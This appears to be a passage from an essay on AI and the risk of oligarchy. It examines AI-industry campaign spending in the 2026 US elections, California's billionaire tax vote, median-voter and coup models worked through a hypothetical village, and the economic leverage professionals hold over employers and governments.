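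The very rich also own things that governments and voters rely on. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, a decision that a government would make in most wars. He bought Twitter the same year and merged it into his AI company, xAI, in 2025. The family of Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle builds AI data centres, took control of the broadcaster CBS in 2025. Owning a network or a platform gives a person some control over what millions of people see. The effect on votes is much harder to estimate, and the 2026 elections give a reason to doubt that it is large.

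### The AI industry in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 congressional elections were the AI industry's first large test of what campaign money could do. It spent mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, White (2026) calculated that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, with $50.2 million helping Democrats and $28.8 million helping Republicans.

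The money came from two networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future favours light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state AI laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it be spent on elections.

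Both networks spent heavily and lost some of their largest bets:

| Contest | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | – | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
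| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint | – | Flint conceded |
| Colorado 8th District | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

In the New York race, Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, set out to beat Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Bores lost, although his supporters at Public First outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one. But Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, points out that the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future still faces an opponent. In Illinois in March, AI and cryptocurrency companies had already "spent big and lost often" (Brown, 2026).

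In South Carolina the money probably helped Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18. *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Musk spent more than $200 million in Texas to help elect the Republican Ken Paxton to the Senate, but that Paxton lost by ten points to James Talarico. One of Talarico's advertisements showed him in front of a wall of televisions, each playing an attack that Musk had paid for. The forecaster Logan Phillips told Gioino that outside spending has long predicted results poorly in his model, while donations from ordinary people predict them well.

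These defeats don't prove that the money had no effect. Donors spend most where their side is in trouble, so Graham might have lost by more without help. It was also a bad year for Republicans generally, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. Many Republicans would have lost close races whoever paid for their advertising. The widely quoted totals for the AI industry's losses also include cryptocurrency money. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted $74.7 million spent on the losing side of twelve competitive races, but $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money spent in the Ohio Senate race alone.

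### Buying loyalty in safe seats

As the election approached, the AI networks mostly stayed out of close contests. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how much the public had turned against AI.

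Donors can benefit from backing a candidate who would have won anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes this spending as a way to buy or reward the loyalty of people who will soon vote on the industry's laws. It also raises the donor's win rate. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that the AI networks copied, backed the winner in about 92 percent of its races. According to White, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive races. Lawmakers who fear the 92 percent figure may give way to an industry that could not have beaten them.

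Direct donations follow the same logic. AI companies and executives gave $108,887 to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and $104,300 to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, according to Citation Needed's *Elections*. Since both men held safe seats and received nearly equal amounts, the gifts make more sense as a way to get a hearing from whichever party governs than as an attempt to decide the winner.

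Election results are a poor measure of what the AI industry's political spending achieved. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and he was mostly right about its effect on who won seats in Congress. The better test will be how the new Congress votes on overriding state AI laws with federal law. That override is Leading the Future's main goal.

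### California's billionaire tax

The very rich did win the contest that most directly affected their own wealth. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on the net worth of Californians with more than $1 billion, mostly to pay for healthcare. Voters rejected it by 52.8 to 47.2 percent. Opponents spent $378.4 million to defeat it and support rival measures, about 11 times the $33.5 million that supporters raised.

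Hwang (2026) reports in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax* that the union behind the measure expected it to raise $100 billion, so the opponents spent less than 40 cents for every $100 at stake. The people who stood to gain had far weaker reasons to spend. Divided among roughly 39 million Californians, $100 billion comes to about $2,600 each, most of which would have come as hospital care rather than cash. Brin stood to lose five million times as much as the average resident stood to gain.

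Money may not have decided the vote. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, opposed the tax from early on, arguing that it would drive wealthy residents and businesses out of the state. He said he preferred a national tax on billionaires. The California Teachers Association and Planned Parenthood's California branch argued that a one-time tax wouldn't fix the state's finances. Voters could have found those arguments convincing without seeing a billionaire's advertisement. Most of those who voted rejected the tax, so the result reflected majority opinion unless the campaign changed enough minds to produce that majority. A three-point shift would have reversed the result, and a campaign of that size could plausibly have produced one.

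Comparison with the congressional races suggests that money works better when the donors themselves don't become the issue. In South Carolina and Texas, opponents campaigned against the donors, while in California the donors had respected allies who made the case on other grounds. Winters would expect the very rich to fight hardest over taxes, and they did. Leading the Future and Public First fought each other over AI safety rules and state laws, which gives the public two sides to choose between. Those disagreements matter less on the billionaire tax, where almost all the big money was on one side.

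### Whose preferences become policy

One state's vote can't show whether the rich usually get their way. The best-known attempt to measure this for the United States is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, and recorded the positions of major interest groups. Then they checked whether the government made the change within four years.

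Average citizens' preferences predict policy fairly well on their own, but not once the analysis includes the preferences of affluent citizens and interest groups. On a comparable scale, Gilens and Page estimate the influence of average citizens at 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, that of the affluent at 0.76 and that of interest groups at 0.56. Proposed changes happened about 18 percent of the time when one in five affluent people supported them, and about 45 percent of the time when four in five did. Support among average citizens made almost no difference to the odds.

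Critics replied that the middle and the affluent usually want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), used the same data and found that majorities of both groups were on the same side in about 90 percent of cases. On the 185 questions where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent. Peter Enns had argued in 2015 that average citizens can get the policies they want because richer people happen to want them too. Gilens and Page answered that this is representation by coincidence, and that people who get their way only when someone richer agrees have no influence of their own.

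The critics show that American government was much less hostile to the middle class than the word "oligarchy" suggests. But agreement with the rich protects the middle class only while the two groups' interests align, and AI could make those interests diverge. A policy that raises the return on data centres at the expense of salaries would be good for large shareholders and bad for most employees, including well-paid ones. If more of politics were about such questions, the share of cases where the groups disagree would rise above 10 percent.

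The study is also limited as evidence about oligarchs. People at its 90th percentile had household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, as Gilens and Page acknowledged. A senior engineer married to a nurse could have that household income. Surveys reach far too few billionaires to measure their opinions, so the study used the affluent as a proxy. Its most direct finding is that government responded to households like those of successful professionals. AI now threatens the salaries of these professionals, who, if the finding still holds, are the one group of ordinary earners that government responds to.

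### The loop from inequality to weaker democracy

Political influence can also feed back into the economy. Bell and Korinek (2023), in *AI's Economic Peril*, describe a loop in which AI raises inequality, inequality weakens democracy, and weaker democracy produces policies that raise inequality again. They call the result a multiplier effect. Suppose AI adds one unit of inequality and each trip around the loop adds a fraction *r* of the previous addition. The total is then 1 + *r* + *r*² + ..., which equals 1/(1 − *r*) if *r* is below one. If *r* is 0.2, the loop makes the original increase a quarter larger, and if *r* is 0.5, the loop doubles it. If *r* is one or more, inequality grows without limit until something outside the loop intervenes. Nobody has measured *r*, but because it is the product of all the links, one weak link is enough to keep it small.

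AI is likely to increase inequality, but it could also narrow some pay gaps. Profits that go to a few owners widen the gap at the top. Lower pay for lawyers and analysts narrows the gap between them and electricians, and in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, wages outside knowledge work rise a great deal. A standard measure of income inequality might therefore hardly change while the largest fortunes multiply. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, adds that the starting point matters because AI has arrived in an America that is already extremely unequal, unlike the America of the 1950s.

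The strongest recent evidence linking inequality to weaker democracy comes from Eli Rau and Susan Stokes, in *Income Inequality and the Erosion of Democracy in the Twenty-First Century* (2025). They compared democracies around the world to see where elected leaders had undermined the institutions that restrain them, such as courts, the press and fair elections. Inequality was one of the strongest predictors, and the association held for income and wealth and under several definitions of erosion. Being rich or having a long democratic history did not make an unequal country safe. This is hard to reconcile with Lipset's view that prosperity protects democracy.

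Rau and Stokes's evidence is observational, so a third factor, such as long-standing ethnic or regional division, might raise both inequality and the risk of democratic erosion. Erosion also differs from oligarchy, because a president who packs the courts gains power for himself and may use it against the rich as easily as for them. The result supports the claim that inequality endangers democracy, but it doesn't show that the very rich end up in charge.

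The last link in the argument is that weaker democracy leads to policies that favour the rich. The American tax cuts of the 1920s are an example, though they happened in a working democracy. The decades that followed, when the richest lost ground, are a counterexample. In 2026, American voters partly broke the link. AI companies' political spending made AI a more visible issue, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and many voters then turned against the industry's data centres and the candidates it backed.

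California offers the clearest recent case of wealth becoming political influence. Alongside the billionaire tax, voters considered Proposition 42, a billionaire-backed measure that prohibits future wealth taxes in the state. Hwang reported on November 9 that it led by 51.6 to 48.4 percent, and Hong reported two days later that it had passed. The union that proposed the billionaire tax plans to try again in 2028, but it may have to undo Proposition 42 first.

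## The middle class as the deciding vote between rich and poor

In the vote on California's billionaire tax, people near the middle of the electorate decided the outcome, as Aristotle thought the middle class should. Economists and political scientists have modelled how someone in that position votes, and their models predict different results when that person gets poorer. "Middle class" here means people near the middle of the income distribution, whatever their job.

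### The tax that the middle voter wants

Suppose voters choose one tax rate for all incomes, and the government divides the revenue equally among everyone. Poor people want a high rate and rich people want a low one. The rate preferred by the voter in the middle, known as the median voter, wins because a majority would oppose any higher or lower rate.

Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, used this idea to explain why governments had grown. A few very high incomes pull the mean above the median, so the median voter gains when everyone pays in proportion to income and gets the same amount back. When countries extended the vote to poorer people, the deciding voter became poorer and wanted more redistribution. Meltzer and Richard noted that, by this reasoning alone, the median voter would make all incomes equal. In their model, the median voter stops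 short of that because people work less when they keep less of their pay.

A simpler version comes from Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). A person with income *y* pays tax at rate *t* and keeps (1 − *t*)*y*. Taxation also wastes some income, because it costs money to collect and discourages work and investment. Suppose the waste is *t*²/2 of all income, so a 10 percent tax wastes half a percent and a 50 percent tax wastes 12.5 percent. If mean income is *m*, everyone gets back (*t* − *t*²/2)*m*, and this person ends up with

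(1 − *t*)*y* + (*t* − *t*²/2)*m*.

A slightly higher rate costs the person *y* for each unit of tax and brings in (1 − *t*)*m*. The best rate is where these are equal:

*t* = 1 − *y*/*m*.

Anyone with an above-average income wants no tax at all. The winning rate is 1 minus the median income divided by the mean.

In a hypothetical village of fifteen people, the median income is 50 and the mean is 80. AI takes over the work of the village's one professional, whose income falls from 140 to 40, and its one owner's income rises from 600 to 1,000. The median falls to 40 and the mean rises to 100.

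| Villagers | Income before AI | Income after AI | Preferred tax before | Preferred tax after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven poor people | 20 | 20 | 75% | 80% |
| One person in the middle | 50 | 50 | 37.5% | 50% |
| Five people slightly better off | 54 | 54 | 32.5% | 46% |
| The professional | 140 | 40 | 0% | 60% |
| The owner | 600 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% |

Before AI, the villager with an income of 50 has the deciding vote, and the tax is 37.5 percent. Afterwards, the former professional, who used to want no tax, casts the deciding vote for a tax of 60 percent.

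After taxes and transfers, the median voter has 58, up from 55.6 before AI. Everyone except the professional ends up better off, including the owner, who keeps 442 instead of 399. If real elections worked like this, a squeezed middle class could claim a large part of the owners' gains just by voting.

The tax can rise without the middle becoming poorer in absolute terms. If the median rose from 50 to 55 while the mean rose from 80 to 110, the tax would go up to 50 percent. If AI raised all incomes in the same proportion, the tax would not change.

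How far displaced professionals fall also matters. If the village's professional had fallen to 60 instead of 40, the median would have stayed at 50 and the tax would have risen only to about 51 percent, entirely because of the owner's gain. In a real country, millions of people would have to fall from above the median to below it to shift it much. So far AI has mainly reduced the hiring of young graduates, which is not enough to do that.

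Both tax rates depend on a guess about how much taxation wastes. If it wastes twice as much as assumed, they halve, to about 19 and 30 percent. Meltzer and Richard's model also has no capital, so all income comes from work. An AI company's profits don't shrink because its owner works less, but they may shrink if investors build elsewhere. Nobody knows whether investors building elsewhere would limit taxes more or less than people's reluctance to work.

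### A comfortable middle class as a buffer

Acemoglu and Robinson also ask when the rich would rather end majority rule, by a coup or by repression, than accept what the majority decides. Both are expensive because they disrupt the economy, so the rich compare that cost with what they lose through taxes under democracy.

On this account, a large and comfortable middle class is a buffer between rich and poor. If its members cast the deciding vote and are fairly well off, taxes stay moderate and the rich have little reason to overturn elections. The buffer can fail if the middle class becomes poorer or too small. If the village's professional had fallen all the way to 20, the poor would have had eight of the fifteen votes and set a tax of about 80 percent.

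Suppose that suppressing democracy would cost everyone 45 percent of their income, and that the owner would pay no tax afterwards.

| The owner | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Income before tax | 600 | 1,000 |
| Tax paid, minus transfer received | 201 | 558 |
| Share of income lost under democracy | 33% | 56% |
| Income left under democracy | 399 | 442 |
| Income left after suppressing it | 330 | 550 |

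The owner tolerates democracy before AI and would rather suppress it afterwards. Almost all of the change comes from the higher tax rate. If the rate had stayed at 37.5 percent, the owner would have lost about 34 percent of the larger income.

This result also depends on the guess about waste. With twice the waste and a 30 percent tax, the owner loses only 28 percent after AI and leaves democracy alone. The example therefore shows how the buffer can fail, but not how likely it is to fail.

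The owner also might not act, because after AI the owner is richer under democracy than before, even at the higher tax. The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that the rich in wealthy countries put up with redistribution because they remain rich after it, while a coup might fail and cost them much more. As Ansell and Samuels (2015) recount in *Inequality and Democratic Survival*, Przeworski and his colleagues found that no democracy had collapsed above an income of about $6,000 per person in 1975 dollars. Acemoglu and Robinson later argued that the link between national income and changes of regime was spurious. The disagreement is partly about what owners want, since an owner who wants as much money as possible would prefer 550 to 442, while one who mainly wants to stay rich and safe would prefer 442 with no upheaval.

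Voters could also avert a coup by cutting the tax. In the village, a rate of about 49 percent would reduce the owner's loss to 45 percent, just low enough to make suppression not worth it. The median voter would lose only about 0.6 out of 58, because small changes near a person's favourite rate hardly affect them. The poor would lose about 3 each, and the owner would gain 108. The rich can therefore win a large tax cut by making a believable threat, without any coup.

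Acemoglu and Robinson add that the rich may not trust the promise, because voters can raise the tax again once the danger has passed. If the owner thinks there is an even chance that they will, voters have to offer a rate of about 37 percent, almost exactly the rate before AI. If the owner thinks the promise has less than about a one in five chance of lasting, even a tax of zero isn't enough.

A buffer is different from a check on the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson's comfortable middle class keeps the peace by costing the rich little, unlike Meltzer and Richard's, which costs them money. Such a buffer protects elections, but a country could have one, hold free elections for a century and still let its richest citizens keep nearly everything they wanted to keep. Acemoglu and Robinson also warn that a middle class that gets too rich is indistinguishable from the rich and no longer works as a buffer.

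According to the same book, however, a regime that wants to use force often needs support from the well-off people just below the top, who have less to gain from it than the very rich. Before AI, democracy costs the village's professional 20 percent of income. If suppressing it cost only 15 percent, both the professional and the owner would gain by doing so. After AI, the professional gains from democracy and has no reason to help the owner end it. A poorer middle class may therefore give the rich a stronger motive to suppress democracy but fewer allies to help them do it.

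The owner in this example can only accept the vote or suppress it, which is probably the example's most important limitation for a rich country today. Rich people can also campaign against a tax, as they did in California, and doing so costs them far less than losing 45 percent of their income. Acemoglu and Robinson accept the general point, and write that elites with enough power inside a democracy do not need coups. That kind of power is much closer to oligarchy as defined here than a military takeover is.

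### Whether unequal countries redistribute more

Countries with more unequal incomes tend to redistribute less, though they should redistribute more if the median voter decided taxes. The economic historian Peter Lindert called this the Robin Hood paradox. *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?* tested Meltzer and Richard's median voter model on U.S. states from 1979 to 1991 and found little evidence for it.

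*The Political Puzzle of Rising Inequality* (Lupu and Pontusson, 2023) tracks inequality in twelve rich democracies using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when all incomes are equal to 1 when one person has all the income. Between 1995 and 2007, the Gini for working-age households rose on average by only 0.1 percent before taxes and benefits, but by 7.1 percent after them. In Sweden, it fell by 14.3 percent before taxes and benefits but rose by 3.7 percent after them. Governments had made their welfare states less generous or had let them fall behind changes in society and the labour market.

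Some of the evidence is more favorable to the model. The Gini coefficient doesn't measure the gap between median and mean income, which the model depends on. Measured by the income share of the richest tenth, redistribution increased in seven of the twelve countries over the same years. Lupu and Pontusson also cite earlier work on 1979 to 2000, which found that redistribution and inequality among working-age households moved together over time in nine of ten countries. The exception was the United States, where AI companies' profits are now accumulating.

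The model could be wrong in several ways. Poor people vote less, so the median voter is richer than the median citizen. If two of the village's seven poor people didn't vote after AI, the deciding voter would be the one on 50 and the tax would be 50 percent instead of 60. People also vote on things other than income. Acemoglu and Robinson show that where politics divides along ethnic or religious lines, the deciding voter can be a rich member of the majority group, and greater inequality within that group can then lower taxes. Gilens and Page's findings on American policy also suggest that the winning side may not get the policy it voted for.

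### Whether the middle sides with the poor

An earlier study, *The Structure of Inequality and the Politics of Redistribution* (Lupu and Pontusson, 2011), suggests that the shape of inequality matters more than the amount. Lupu and Pontusson argue that people in the middle sympathise with those whose lives resemble their own, who live in the same neighbourhoods, send their children to the same schools and have relatives in the same position. They therefore expect the middle to side with the poor when middle incomes are close to those of the poor and far from those of the affluent.

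To test this, they measured the skew of full-time employees' pay. They divided the ratio of 90th-percentile pay to median pay by the ratio of median pay to 10th-percentile pay. Skew is above 1 when median pay is proportionally closer to the bottom than to the top. In Sweden around 2000, the 90th percentile earned 1.69 times the median and the median earned 1.39 times the 10th percentile, so skew was 1.22. Swedish taxes and benefits reduced inequality among working-age households by 35.5 percent. In the United States, the ratios were 2.20 and 2.06, so skew was only slightly above 1, and taxes and benefits reduced inequality by 16.2 percent.

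Across 15 countries between 1969 and 2005, greater skew was associated with more redistribution, after adjusting for turnout, unions, unemployment and the electoral system. Overall pay inequality made no detectable difference. When pay in the upper half became more equal by one standard deviation, redistribution fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average of about 25. This effect is modest but would roughly double over time, because about half of any change carries over from one observation to the next.

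Redistribution might instead affect skew, since generous benefits can push up the lowest wages. Lupu and Pontusson reply that they measured pay before redistribution, that the pattern also appears within countries over time, and that redistribution would not obviously widen pay gaps at the top. Surveys partly support their explanation. Middle-income people favoured reducing income differences more strongly where skew was higher, but middle-income Americans favoured it less than their country's skew would suggest. Lupu and Pontusson attribute this to the concentration of racial and ethnic minorities among the poor.

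Applied to AI, this argument leads to almost the opposite of Meltzer and Richard's answer. If AI lowers the pay of lawyers, analysts and engineers, it brings people at the 90th percentile closer to the median. If their pay in the United States fell by 10 percent relative to the median, starting from the 2000 figures, skew would drop from about 1.07 to 0.96 and redistribution would fall by about one percentage point. The middle class would have more in common with struggling professionals and relatively less with the poor.

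This prediction has a serious weakness, because the pay data leave out income from capital. Someone at the 90th percentile of employees is a successful professional, not the owner of an AI company. If AI moved money from professionals to owners, measured skew would fall while the gap between the middle and the top grew enormously. The data also cover only people with full-time jobs, so they leave out graduates whom nobody hired.

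The answer may depend on who pays and who benefits. A middle class that has grown closer to professionals may well resist higher taxes on both groups to fund benefits for the poor. It might not resist a tax on AI profits, since middle-class families rarely live near the people who receive those profits or send their children to the same schools. Lupu and Pontusson's measure counts all redistribution together, so it can't separate the two cases. It is also not clear that AI has started to reduce professionals' pay, as Edlich and Slok found no significant effect on the pay of high earners.

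AI could also change the lower half of the distribution. Displaced office workers competing for shop and restaurant jobs would hold down the lowest wages and lower skew further. If AI instead made cleaners and care workers scarcer and better paid, the poor would move closer to the middle and skew would rise.

### Rising groups that want protection from the state

Ansell and Samuels, in *Inequality and Democratization*, dispute the assumption in the models so far that the rich mainly fear being taxed by the poor. They argue that democracy is more likely to emerge when groups that are getting richer but have no say in government demand one. As these groups grow richer, they have more to lose to a ruler who answers to nobody and can take their property. They want protection from the state and have little interest in sharing their income with poorer people.

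In their 2015 paper, Ansell and Samuels apply the argument to the survival of democracies. They argue that the important conflict is among the well-off, over who pays taxes and who benefits from public spending, and that the poor matter little because they have so little to tax. Merchants, industrialists and skilled workers accept taxes that pay for things they use, such as schools and public works. Landowners who paid almost nothing under the old regime have the most to lose. Ansell and Samuels find that democracies collapse more often where land is unequally owned and the landed elite is strong, but not where incomes are unequal. If fear of the poor were the main threat to democracy, income inequality should also make collapse more likely.

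If this version of the argument is right, the middle class restrained rulers when it was rising and had growing property of its own to defend. Salaried professionals facing AI are in nearly the reverse position. Their incomes may fall, most of their property is a mortgaged house, and they already have the vote. The owners of AI companies are the group whose wealth is growing fastest, and they already have lawyers, lobbyists and access to ministers. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect a poorer professional class to become a stronger check.

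Courts and constitutions give the rich a reason to keep democracy, because they protect a billionaire's property from a strongman as well as from the poor. *Gaming Democracy* (2013) adds that elites may prefer democracy to dictatorship if they can build obstacles to redistribution into it beforehand. That research concerns countries leaving dictatorship, but California's new ban on wealth taxes is an obstacle of this kind. Ansell and Samuels (2018) argue more generally that economic elites often succeed in designing democratic institutions in their own interest. Where they have succeeded, a very rich person has little reason to suppress elections.

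How strongly AI owners oppose democracy could depend on whether their wealth is more like land or factories. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that landowners are the most hostile to democracy because land can't be moved, so voters can tax it heavily, while investors can take their money abroad. A finished data centre can't be moved either, but when its chips need replacing, the owner can put the new ones in another country. That makes AI companies more like industrialists, who can limit their taxes by threatening to invest elsewhere, without changing the constitution.

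### What comparisons between countries can show

Most of the cross-country evidence that people cite about the middle class measures inequality, not the size of the middle class. Ansell and Samuels point out that theories blaming redistribution for the fall of democracies treat a low Gini coefficient as a sign of a large middle class. If it is, the evidence that a large middle class protects democracy is mixed. Several studies found that unequal democracies break down more often, while Teorell (2010) and Gassebner, Lamla and Vreeland (2013) found no overall relationship. Rau and Stokes found that inequality predicts the gradual erosion of democracy, which is closer to what worries people about rich countries today. *Inequality and Democratization* reports no clear and consistent relationship across countries between democracy, inequality and redistribution.

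The Gini coefficient is also a poor measure of the size of the middle class. When a country has only two income levels, the coefficient equals the poorer group's share of the population minus its share of income. Suppose half the people in a country earn 50 and half earn 150. The poorer half has a quarter of the income, so the coefficient is 0.5 − 0.25, or 0.25. In another country, 99 percent of people earn about 75 and 1 percent earn 2,600. The poorer group has about 74 percent of the income, so the coefficient is 0.99 − 0.74, also about 0.25. The first country is evenly divided between two income groups and has no very rich people, while the second has an enormous middle class and a tiny, very rich elite. Anyone studying oligarchy would want to distinguish these countries, but their Gini coefficients are the same.

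Counting the people in the middle directly would solve that problem but leave another, because good government can create a middle class as well as result from one. Acemoglu and Robinson give the example of Sweden, whose equality today partly reflects seventy years of egalitarian policy. Comparing Sweden with a more unequal country would show that a broad middle class and strong institutions occur together, but not which came first.

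An oligarchy that leaves elections in place would not show up in studies of democratic collapse, just as it would not in Lipset's tables. Most of the cases in those studies come from industrialising countries where new middle classes were forming, and none is a rich democracy in which machines took over the work of an established professional class.

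## Leverage from being needed by employers and the state

"Middle class" here means professionals and managers. People have power because they can vote and because others need them. Employers need their work, governments need their taxes, and both need staff who will carry out decisions. Several writers on AI think democracy depends on this leverage at least as much as on elections, and they expect AI to remove it.

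Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave the argument its best-known form in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He said that democracy's balance of power is "premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value", and that inequality becomes frightening without that leverage. He repeated the point in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) and added that he worried the loss was already starting. Amodei sells the technology, so he knows it well but also gains when people believe it is powerful. But the argument is older than his company and doesn't depend on his word.

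### Why elites accepted democracy

Garfinkel (2021) notes in *Is democracy a fad?* that states have existed for about five thousand years, and that nearly all of them were dictatorships until about two centuries ago. He draws on Acemoglu and Robinson to explain the change. Industrialisation gave elites less to fear from democracy, because a factory is harder to divide among the poor than an estate, and because educated workers made factory owners richer. It also made refusing democracy more dangerous, because workers in cities could form crowds, mass armies armed ordinary men, and unrest in one place could disrupt a long supply chain.

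Garfinkel thinks that widespread automation would undo both changes. If machines did nearly all the work, strikes and draft resistance would not hurt elites, and automated policing might make protests easy to suppress. A large population living on welfare payments would also have good reason to demand radical redistribution, so elites would have more to lose from majority rule. He would bet on democracy receding over the next several centuries, partly because it has been so unusual, but he grants that theories about why it spread are very hard to confirm.

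The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviewed research on why rulers gave up power and found that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when governments needed soldiers and money. He doubts that fear of revolution was the main cause. He also questions the claim that owners supported public education because they needed skilled workers. Owners as a group may need an educated population, but the benefits of schools take decades to arrive and spread so widely that no single factory owner had much reason to support them.

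In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes a worst case, which he calls a tail risk, in which AI ends the mutual dependence between owners of capital and workers. Even a feudal lord needed a steward to run the estate, a clerk to keep the accounts and peasants to grow the food. In the industrial economy, owners came to depend on executives, scientists and administrators. According to Carvalho, this professional class drove the move of manufacturing abroad and the attack on union power, which reduced owners' need for factory workers but not for professionals. AI that does cognitive work, followed by capable robots, would end their need for both. Owners would then have no material interest in the population's health or education, and no reason to pay for a basic income.

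Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations look after people who earn them money or can threaten their hold on power. Technology companies, for example, gave programmers free meals and did their laundry because programmers' skills were scarce. Drago and Laine expect companies and governments to stop investing in people once AI does the work better and more cheaply.

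Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition is enough to erode people's leverage over employers and the state without anyone planning it, because a company or state that keeps people in jobs that AI does better will fall behind its rivals. They distinguish explicit influence, such as voting, from the implicit influence people have because institutions can't run without them. People rarely notice the implicit kind, since no society has ever been without it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that control will eventually pass to AI systems themselves, which would not be oligarchy, because no group of people would be ruling. But if institutions stop needing most people, a few owners could take advantage long before any AI system did.

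### What a strike costs

Workers' leverage over an employer can be written as the output the employer loses each day they stop work, multiplied by the number of days it takes to replace them. If an insurance company's 100 claims assessors together produce work worth $100,000 a day, and hiring and training replacements takes 60 working days, the company loses $6 million of output when they all stop work at once.

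| Situation | Assessors | Output lost per day | Days to replace them | Total leverage | Leverage per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | $100,000 | 60 | $6 million | $60,000 |
| AI could take over 70 percent of the work at once | 100 | $30,000 | 60 | $1.8 million | $18,000 |
| AI could take over all the work within two days | 100 | $100,000 | 2 | $200,000 | $2,000 |
| AI prepares every claim, but the law requires an assessor to approve it | 30 | $100,000 | 60 | $6 million | $200,000 |

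In the second and third rows, nobody has lost a job. Leverage depends on what the employer could do if the staff walked out, so it can fall well before employment does. Experienced professionals still have their jobs, but that doesn't prove they could win a dispute.

The product leaves out how long the workers can last without pay. If the assessors' savings run out after 20 days, their leverage without AI is $2 million instead of $6 million. Professionals with savings can hold out longer than people who live paycheck to paycheck, so property adds to the leverage they get from their occupation.

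Most professionals never strike. They bargain individually, using their ability to leave, and in a competitive market their pay roughly reflects what the employer would lose without them. Pay is therefore a better guide to individual leverage than the labour share. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) shows that the labour share can fall while wages rise, so the record-low American labour share doesn't by itself show that employers need workers less. Edlich and Slok found no significant effect on high earners' pay, which suggests that well-paid professionals still had most of their individual leverage in 2025.

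Restraining billionaires also takes far more leverage than winning a pay rise. Strikes have political force when they stop enough production to frighten people well beyond one company. Carvalho follows Acemoglu and Robinson in arguing that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly to prevent riots and strikes. But miners, dockers and railway workers did much of that striking. If AI replaced only office work, professionals would lose leverage they have rarely used for political ends, while the workers who have traditionally used strikes that way could still do so.

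### Who pays for the government

Taxes on work probably supplied about two-thirds of American federal revenue in the 2024 fiscal year. Payroll taxes brought in about 35 percent of revenue and the personal income tax about 49 percent, and wages make up roughly two-thirds of the income Americans report. In Britain, income tax and National Insurance contributions, which fall mostly on pay, bring in about two-fifths of public revenue. Corporate taxes are much smaller. Drago and Laine put them at 11.5 percent of revenue in 2022 for the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

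Employees can't easily threaten to withhold these taxes, because employers deduct them before paying them. Their leverage is indirect, since a government that relies on taxing wages collects more when its citizens are healthy, skilled and employed, and so has a reason to want them to prosper. Kulveit and colleagues add that even routine tax collection relies on most people complying without being forced.

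If AI shrinks the total paid in wages, that reason gets weaker, but probably slowly. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, give a formula, which they take from Korinek and Lockwood, for the most that a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of national output:

(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is capital's share of income, so 1 − α is the labour share, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is about 46 percent of output when the labour share is 60 percent. It falls to about 37 percent when the labour share is 45 percent, as in the extreme scenario for 2030 described earlier.

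American federal taxes on work raise only about 11.5 percent of output, far below either ceiling. To keep raising that much, the government would have to increase the average federal tax on pay from about 19 percent to about 26 percent. Workers would hate this, but it is feasible, and the government would still get most of its revenue from taxing their pay. The ceiling would fall to 11.5 percent only when the labour share fell to about 12 percent. Governments would need other sources of revenue well before then.

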